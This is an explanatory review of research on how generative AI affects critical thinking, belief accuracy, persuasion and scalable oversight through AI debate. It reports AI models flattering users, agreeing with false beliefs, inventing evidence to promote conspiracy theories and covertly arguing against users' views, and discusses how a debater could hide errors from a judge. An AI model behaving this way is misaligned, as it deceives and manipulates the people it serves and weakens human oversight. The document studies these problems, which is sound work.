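*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it. For each task, they reported whether they had thought critically, and how confident they were in the AI's ability to do it and in their own. They also rated how much effort the AI had saved or added in six mental activities, such as recalling facts and evaluating ideas.

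People reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks. For example, a teacher noticed that an AI-generated picture for a lesson on hand washing had no soap dispensers, and changed the instructions to include them. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Overall, people felt that thinking took less effort with AI.

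The kind of task could explain both people's confidence in AI and their lack of checking, without trust making them careless. Someone who uses AI to tidy up a routine email, for example, has good reason to trust it and little reason to check the result closely. The 59% is not the share of all AI use that involves critical thinking, because Lee and colleagues asked for different types of task and participants chose their own examples.

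Reported effort is also a poor measure of skill. People may put in less effort because they are working carelessly or because the task has become easier. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have carefully judged that it needed no changes. People can also misjudge their own thinking, as Fernandes's participants did when they overestimated their scores on logic problems.

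*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in AI, their use of it and how they thought about their coursework. Those who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported weaker thinking habits. For each standard deviation of extra AI use, students scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand why something works.

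The published confidence interval for the last figure is 0.09 to 0.34, which can't be right for an estimate of −0.21. The paper's charts show the need for understanding falling as AI use rises, so the interval is probably missing its minus signs.

The link with reflection is strong, but students' opinions about AI may have inflated it. A student who believes that AI makes people lazy might report both avoiding it and thinking carefully. Choudhuri and colleagues ran standard checks for distortions caused by asking everything in one survey and found no sign of them, but such checks can't rule out this kind of bias.

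The associations were about as strong among students with more experience of AI as among those with less. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that experience doesn't protect students. But if regular use gradually wore down thinking habits, we might expect the associations to be stronger among the more experienced students.

### Which came first?

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, studied the same question with 666 people of different ages and levels of education. PsyPost (2025) reports that the survey tested people's critical thinking as well as asking them to rate themselves, which is an advantage over the other two surveys. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports that heavy users of AI tools did worse, especially younger ones. Gerlich argues that cognitive offloading explains the link, because people who use AI more hand over more of their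 thinking and so practise it less. But the same correlations would appear if people who already think less critically use AI more because they prefer to offload their thinking.

Suppose 500 students enjoy hard thinking and score 80 on a reasoning test, and another 500 don't enjoy it and score 60. After chatbots arrive, 100 students from the first group and 300 from the second become heavy users, and nobody's score changes. The heavy users average (100 × 80 + 300 × 60) ÷ 400 = 65, and the other students average (400 × 80 + 200 × 60) ÷ 600 ≈ 73. A survey would find that heavy users score about eight points lower, even though chatbots had no effect on anyone's score.

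Some evidence suggests that people's thinking habits affect how they use AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. Choudhuri and colleagues describe the need for understanding as a stable difference between people. If so, it is more likely to influence how much students use AI than to result from that use.

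*PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily do for them, and they later remembered less of the material on supervised tests. This is better evidence of harm than a one-off survey because the records cover the years before and after chatbots arrived. However, other things may have changed over those years, and the tests measured memory rather than critical thinking.

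*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bari, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning of only 22 people. Participants answered seven short questions, including the bat-and-ball puzzle, and nearly all said they had done so without AI. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship.

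### Brain recordings during essay writing

The best-known study on this subject, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), used electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays. Its 54 participants, from universities close to one another, wrote one essay in each of three sessions. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools.

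They used these recordings to estimate connectivity, which Kosmyna described to WBUR (2025) as how much different areas of the brain communicate. Connectivity was weakest overall in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. People who had used ChatGPT also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them a few minutes later.

Only 18 people came back for a fourth session. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had worked without tools now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt" for the possible long-term harm from relying on AI.

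The fourth session bears most directly on lasting harm, but it is also the weakest part of the study. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times. Any difference could therefore reflect missed practice rather than a loss of ability. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that participants were writing on familiar topics, and that nobody repeated a topic with the same tool to show how much familiarity alone mattered. The sessions spanned four months, but each person in the ChatGPT group had written only three essays with it.

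Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, which would still require about 100 people.

Lower connectivity could reflect less thinking, but it could also reflect a different strategy, shifting attention or lower motivation. The researchers counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have less brain activity overall. In some frequency bands, the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search-engine group.

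The chatbot group's difficulty quoting their essays is easier to interpret, but it is weak evidence about reasoning. People find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group without tools, so using an outside aid did not in itself harm recall.

*FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025) rejects the claim that chatbots make people "dumber" and asks journalists not to write about "brain rot" or "brain damage". The study's data indeed show none of these effects. But the researchers' own summary says ChatGPT users "underperformed" at the neural level, which encourages such claims by treating more connectivity as better performance.

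### Handing over beliefs, values and actions

Chat logs show what people ask AI to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated the conversations and summarised the patterns.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misrepresents their view and they send it anyway, their action doesn't fit their values.

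The researchers could rarely tell from a log what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. The table combines their definitions of severe cases with approximate rates from Anthropic.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
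| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Users mostly sought this help themselves, asking whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and they usually accepted the reply.

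These rates are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a program that rated every conversation as mild would be within one level in all but the severe cases. A few false alarms also matter when real cases are rare. If Claude wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300 conversations it rated that way would be mistakes.

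Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models improved, users may also have sent fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the total.

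Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own. The lower ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

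Developers often use people's preferences to train chatbots, so high ratings could encourage this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to choose among possible replies to 360 invented prompts, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly avoided the disempowering ones.

It is hard to tell from a chat log whether someone's thinking has changed. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a person relied on Claude more over time. They also couldn't see what users believed beforehand, whether they also asked a friend, or, in most cases, what they did next. Someone who asks Claude for a message to send to an ex-partner may be able to write one without help.

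Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from deskilling. The person who sends the misleading comment about the forest could still have written a better one, so they have lost no skill. Someone with satellite navigation who forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where they want.

### Skills and basic capacities

In a 2026 review, the psychologists Trent Cash, Megan Kelly, Brooke Macnamara and Evan Risko distinguish specific skills from basic cognitive abilities. According to Dolan's summary, they argue that skills such as solving algebra problems or flying an aeroplane develop through practice and fade without it, so people who hand them over to AI risk losing them. Basic abilities, such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), change little with practice at particular tasks. Someone may forget how to do long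 division, but their working memory will probably stay much the same.

Using chatbots may weaken people's knowledge as well as their skills. Dolan describes a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which students who researched a topic with a chatbot remembered less about it 45 days later than students who used traditional methods. In experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, people read the same facts either in a chatbot's summary or through a web search. Those who read the summary later wrote shorter advice with fewer facts.

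The distinction between skills and basic abilities makes a general decline in intelligence seem unlikely, but it gives less reason to doubt a decline in critical thinking. Judging an argument about vaccines, for instance, takes knowledge of the subject and skill at weighing evidence, both of which can fade. It also takes willingness to make the effort, which is neither a skill nor a basic ability. A person could keep an excellent working memory and still lose the habit of questioning what they read.

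The review is theoretical, and Cash and colleagues don't know how long-term use of AI affects people's ability to monitor their own thinking, or whether people will come to mistake an AI's ideas for their own. They also ask whether young children are at particular risk, since children are still developing the abilities that seem stable in adults.

### What a long trial would have to measure

The removal experiments show that a chatbot can reduce what people learn from a task, but most lasted no more than a few weeks. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, but these examined psychological health and well-being, not reasoning.

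A trial of everyday use would need to last at least several months. Many people already use chatbots, so researchers might pay a randomly chosen half of the participants to stop. Everyone would take tests without AI at the start, at the end and some months after the payments stopped. Each test should use new problems, such as finding the flaw in an argument or deciding which of two conflicting reports to believe.

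As with the endoscopists, the researchers would need to separate ability from habit. They could ask people to summarise a misleading article, then give them a similar one and offer money for every error they find. If chatbot users missed more errors than non-users only in the first task, their habits would have changed. If they missed more in both, that would suggest they had lost skill. The researchers could also test working memory to check the review's prediction that basic abilities stay the same.

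With participants' permission, the researchers could also record what people used AI for. Someone who asks for objections to their own argument gets different practice from someone who asks for a finished essay, so averaging their results could hide a benefit for one and a loss for the other.

The main practical difficulty is that many people wouldn't follow their assignment. If 60% of those paid to stop did so, and 10% of the others stopped anyway, the two groups would differ in chatbot use by only 50 percentage points, and a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations would appear as a difference of 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs about 2 × 7.84 ÷ *d*² people in each group. That is about 390 per group if everyone complies, but almost 1,600 if compliance is this poor.

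## Does talking with an AI make people's beliefs more accurate?

Chatbots may change what people believe even if they don't change people's thinking habits. Changes in belief are much easier to measure, because researchers can ask people before and after a conversation how likely they think a claim is to be true. The best-known improvement is in beliefs about conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that facts could hardly change these beliefs.

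### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into a short statement, and participants rated how strongly they believed that statement, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A randomly chosen group then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which had instructions to change their minds and could respond to the evidence they had given. The others chatted with it about an unrelated topic.

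The conversations took about eight minutes. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chats did (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Participants in the first experiment showed no significant rise in belief when researchers contacted them again after 10 days and two months.

Most participants still believed their conspiracy theory after talking with the AI, though less firmly. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the longings that draw people to such theories remain. But participants' beliefs probably became more accurate, since a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

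### Facts or manner?

The AI might have succeeded because of its evidence, its politeness or people's faith in computers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested possible causes by removing them one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original version | 10.9 |
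| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| AI writes about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment, with a newer model** | |
| Original version | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
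| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversations also worked on people with little trust in it. *Just the Facts* therefore suggests that humans could do about as well if they had the same evidence available.

The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so the AI's manner may still account for a few points. Knowing the AI's aim may matter too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an AI's intent to persuade made it less persuasive in an experiment on 60 British policy questions.

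### The same method works for false claims

An AI that changes minds with evidence might be less convincing when the evidence contradicts its position. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

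| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. The largest changes in belief, however, were more common when it argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

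Instructing the AI to be accurate cut the share of plainly false claims in arguments for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of these conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory. Belief in the theories still rose on average, because an AI can mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, even if a fact-checker would find little wrong with each statement on its own.

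When newer models were allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories they were told to promote by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three companies had not done so.

After the misleading conversations, the AI corrected its false claims, and people ended up believing the theories less than they had at the start. This is reassuring about lasting harm, but we would also expect it if people tend to follow the last argument they heard.

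Suppose an AI moves people 12 points towards whichever side it argues for, and argues for the true side in a share *s* of conversations. The average movement towards the truth is

12*s* − 12(1 − *s*) = 24*s* − 12

An AI that argues for the truth 95% of the time would move people 10.8 points in the right direction on average, and one that does so half the time would, on average, move them no closer to the truth. The accuracy of people's beliefs would then depend on the AI's honesty and knowledge, and hardly at all on their own judgement.

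### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the shift towards the persuader's side compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

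| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this coaching did not significantly improve their results.

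In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p. The canvassers had to type, which may not have suited people whose job is to talk to donors.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

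This appears to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where halving the AI's words did not detectably reduce persuasion. But the number of claims fell by only a third, from 26 to 18. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as Hackenburg's data suggest, that drop would reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied. People therefore became more persuaded without becoming better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

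Most of the effect on political opinions wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, it had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The conspiracy study found no decline over two months. Effects on political opinions may fade faster because people hear new arguments about policies more often than about conspiracy theories they believe, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

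### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned people to a conversation about one topic. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely give it a chance to argue about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

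The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The small effect doesn't show that covert arguments are weak, since the topic may have come up too rarely. But the experiment was meant to capture this, because a chatbot can't make people discuss politics. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. People's choice of topics also limits the good that persuasive AI can do, since those with false beliefs may never ask a chatbot to challenge them.

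Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But an advertisement can reach people who never asked for it, so a campaign might still gain more from a weaker message that many people see. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong results in studies have not translated into real-world influence.

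### Why chatbots agree with people

A chatbot can also distort people's beliefs by agreeing with them. This tendency to agree, called sycophancy, probably comes partly from how companies train chatbots. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the program scores highly.

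Suppose people choose between two equally accurate replies and pick the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. A program trained to score replies from these choices will learn to score agreement slightly higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise that score would then agree every time, even though people chose the other reply 40% of the time. Training can therefore turn a mild human preference for agreement into a much stronger tendency in the chatbot.

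*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) lists other possible causes of sycophancy. A model may treat a request for help as a request for confirmation, or continue a conversation in whatever way best fits what the user has already written. The paper also cites tests of seven model families in which the models agreed with a wrong belief 64% of the time on average when a user merely stated it.

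### Advice about personal conflicts

Agreement is harder to recognise as a mistake when the question has no definite answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. Some came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

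On more general questions, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On a seven-point scale, people whose AI endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts from the forum and read a single reply.

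In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some people may have been right, in which case an AI that criticised them would have made their beliefs less accurate. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem, because forum readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. None of the experiments included a neutral AI, so part of the difference may have come from criticism making people less sure of themselves.

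People rated the flattering AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it. Some called it objective or honest, even when it had only echoed their own view. Neither making the AI sound less human nor telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person significantly reduced the effect on their judgement.

These preferences are a technical cause of sycophancy and also give companies a commercial reason to keep it, though the study of Claude conversations suggests that training need not strongly reward it.

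### How true evidence can mislead

Batista and Griffiths show that a chatbot's flattery can mislead even an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The error arises because the reasoner doesn't know how the chatbot chose the evidence.

Suppose Maya is 60% sure that a restaurant is good, but it is bad. Good restaurants get 75% positive reviews and bad ones get 25%. A positive review is three times as likely if the restaurant is good, so it should triple Maya's odds, and a negative review should divide them by three. Maya starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

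An unbiased chatbot picks four reviews at random. A typical selection for a bad restaurant is one positive review and three negative ones, which gives

1.5 × 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.17

Those odds correspond to a probability of about 14%, so Maya has moved towards the truth.

A sycophantic chatbot picks reviews to match Maya's guess, in the proportions that a good restaurant would have. Maya sees three positive reviews and one negative one:

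1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 13.5

Maya is now 93% sure the restaurant is good. Every review was genuine, and she drew the right conclusion from what looked like a random sample. Someone who knew how the chatbot had picked the reviews would have learned nothing from them and stayed at 60%.

Now suppose 100 people ask, and 60 guess that the restaurant is good while 40 guess that it is bad. The chatbot shows each group reviews that fit its guess. Both groups become surer that they are right, but the share who believe the truth hardly changes.

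Batista and Griffiths tested this idea on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told an AI (GPT-5.1) their guess and how confident they were, and it gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

| How the AI chose the next sequence | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
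|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses that the rule is "numbers going up by two" has no reason to reconsider after seeing 8-10-12, but seeing 2-8-14 shows that the guess is wrong. Most people who saw random sequences still didn't find the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong guesses.

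The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. This may not have been sycophancy, because 8-10-12 is an obvious sequence to offer after 2-4-6 whatever the person has guessed. An experiment could check this by hiding the guess from the chatbot. The effect on the user is the same either way.

The analysis also suggests two ways to make it harder for a chatbot to select evidence that fits the user's view. The user can ask for the strongest evidence against an idea, or ask about the idea without revealing their own view.

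### Assistants that write for one side

AI can influence opinions by suggesting words, without arguing or agreeing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that suggested text as they typed, and the researchers had set it to favour one side. People with the assistant argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions were also closer to it.

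Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts on other social issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not reduce the effect. The assistant also influenced people more than simply reading similar suggestions did. Writing with it therefore seems to matter, perhaps because people come to believe what they have just presented as their own view.

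Eight weeks of covert argument had a tiny effect by comparison, possibly because users of the covert chatbot could go for weeks without mentioning economic policy, whereas everyone in the writing experiments had to write about the topic the assistant was biased on. A biased assistant would probably have the most influence on people who write about politics regularly.

### Helping someone reason or persuading them?

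Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this definition, the original conspiracy conversations were persuasion. But people may not inspect the reasons they are given, and false reasons often persuaded participants in the later experiments.

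An AI can give someone good reasons for a belief without helping them reason better. Suppose Tom thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave in the film. An AI could tell him that the astronauts had just twisted the pole, and that the flag kept swinging because there was no air to slow it. Or it could ask him what a flag would do in a vacuum after someone moved it, and let him work out the explanation himself. Tom might reach the same true belief either way, but he would practise testing an explanation only in the second case. However, the second approach might change fewer minds, because people could give up or get the answer wrong.

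The conspiracy experiments offer one hint about whether people learned something more general. In the first of the 2024 experiments, belief in 15 common conspiracy theories also fell by about three points, though each conversation dealt with only one theory. People may have become better at judging such claims, or only their general attitude to conspiracies may have changed. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI promote a conspiracy theory, belief in other theories rose, which suggests the second explanation may be right.

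A better test would include some conspiracies that really happened, such as the Watergate cover-up. After the conversation, people would judge, without AI, a mixture of real and invented conspiracies that they had not discussed. If belief fell equally for both kinds, the AI would only have made people more sceptical. If belief fell only for the invented ones, people would have become better at telling the two apart.

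## Can AI debaters, critics and forecasting assistants help with hard questions?

An AI that argues for one side can lead people away from the truth about as easily as towards it. This matters most when people ask a question whose answer they can't work out or fully check themselves, such as whether a program of 10,000 lines is secure. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposed solution is to have a second AI look for flaws in the first one's answer.

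### How debate is supposed to work

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question while a person judges. The question might be whether a 200-page lease lets a tenant leave their flat early.

1. The first AI argues that it does, and quotes clause 14, which allows tenants to leave after a year.
2. The second AI argues that it doesn't, and quotes clause 3, which limits clause 14 to shops.
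3. The first AI looks for another clause that would help its case, but finds none.
4. The tenant reads the two clauses and sides with the second AI.

The tenant had to check two clauses instead of 200 pages. The second AI did the searching, since it wins by exposing the first AI's mistake.

Debate rests on the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. A false answer usually conflicts with some evidence, which a capable opponent should be able to find. But a debater could hide an error in a 100-step argument, and the opponent might know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

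The judge may also fail to follow the argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the inventors of AI debate raised this worry, and that it becomes more serious as AI systems improve. The paper proposes a process modelled on mediation, in which the AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement, so that oversight depends less on a person catching a lie.

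### Judging a story without reading it

The best-known positive result comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, choosing between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, debated over three rounds, one arguing for each answer. They could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text.

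Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% without any help. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories scored 89% on similar questions, so debate almost made up for not having the text. Judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds.

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. When the judges were AI models, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more.

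The comparison with a single adviser depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose people are right 95% of the time when the adviser defends the right answer and 61% when it defends the wrong one. These figures are invented, but they average 78%, as in the experiment. With an adviser that is right on a share *s* of questions, accuracy would be

61(1 − *s*) + 95*s* = 61 + 34*s*

This reaches 88% when *s* is about 79%, so people with a single adviser that is right more than 79% of the time would do better than they did with debate. Debate is therefore most useful when people have no good reason to trust the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most chatbot users are in the position of a judge with a single adviser, because they are deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

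Khan's judges had two advantages that people often lack. Verified quotations stopped debaters from inventing a different story, and the judges could have understood the text if they had seen it. A person judging a debate about a mathematical proof may have every line in front of them and still not know who is right.

### Debate without a hidden text

Later experiments without the hidden text produced weaker results. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

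People's existing beliefs can also affect how much debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. People were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but debate helped those with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test with human judges. It involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

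Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among people with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is weaker support for debate than it looks. The group that read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of its gain would have appeared if everyone had guessed again. The percentages imply about 92 people in that group and 80 in the other. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the final 57.6% runs from roughly 48% to 68%, which includes 50%. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

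Some people then answered a question about an aspect of the topic they had not seen debated. They were right 58.4% of the time, which again was not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the scores could equally mean that both benefits were small.

Combining several judges looks more promising. When the researchers took each group's majority vote as its answer, 62.5% of the answers after the debate were right. That is close to the 61% expected from the majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time. Answers given with more confidence were also right more often. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence.

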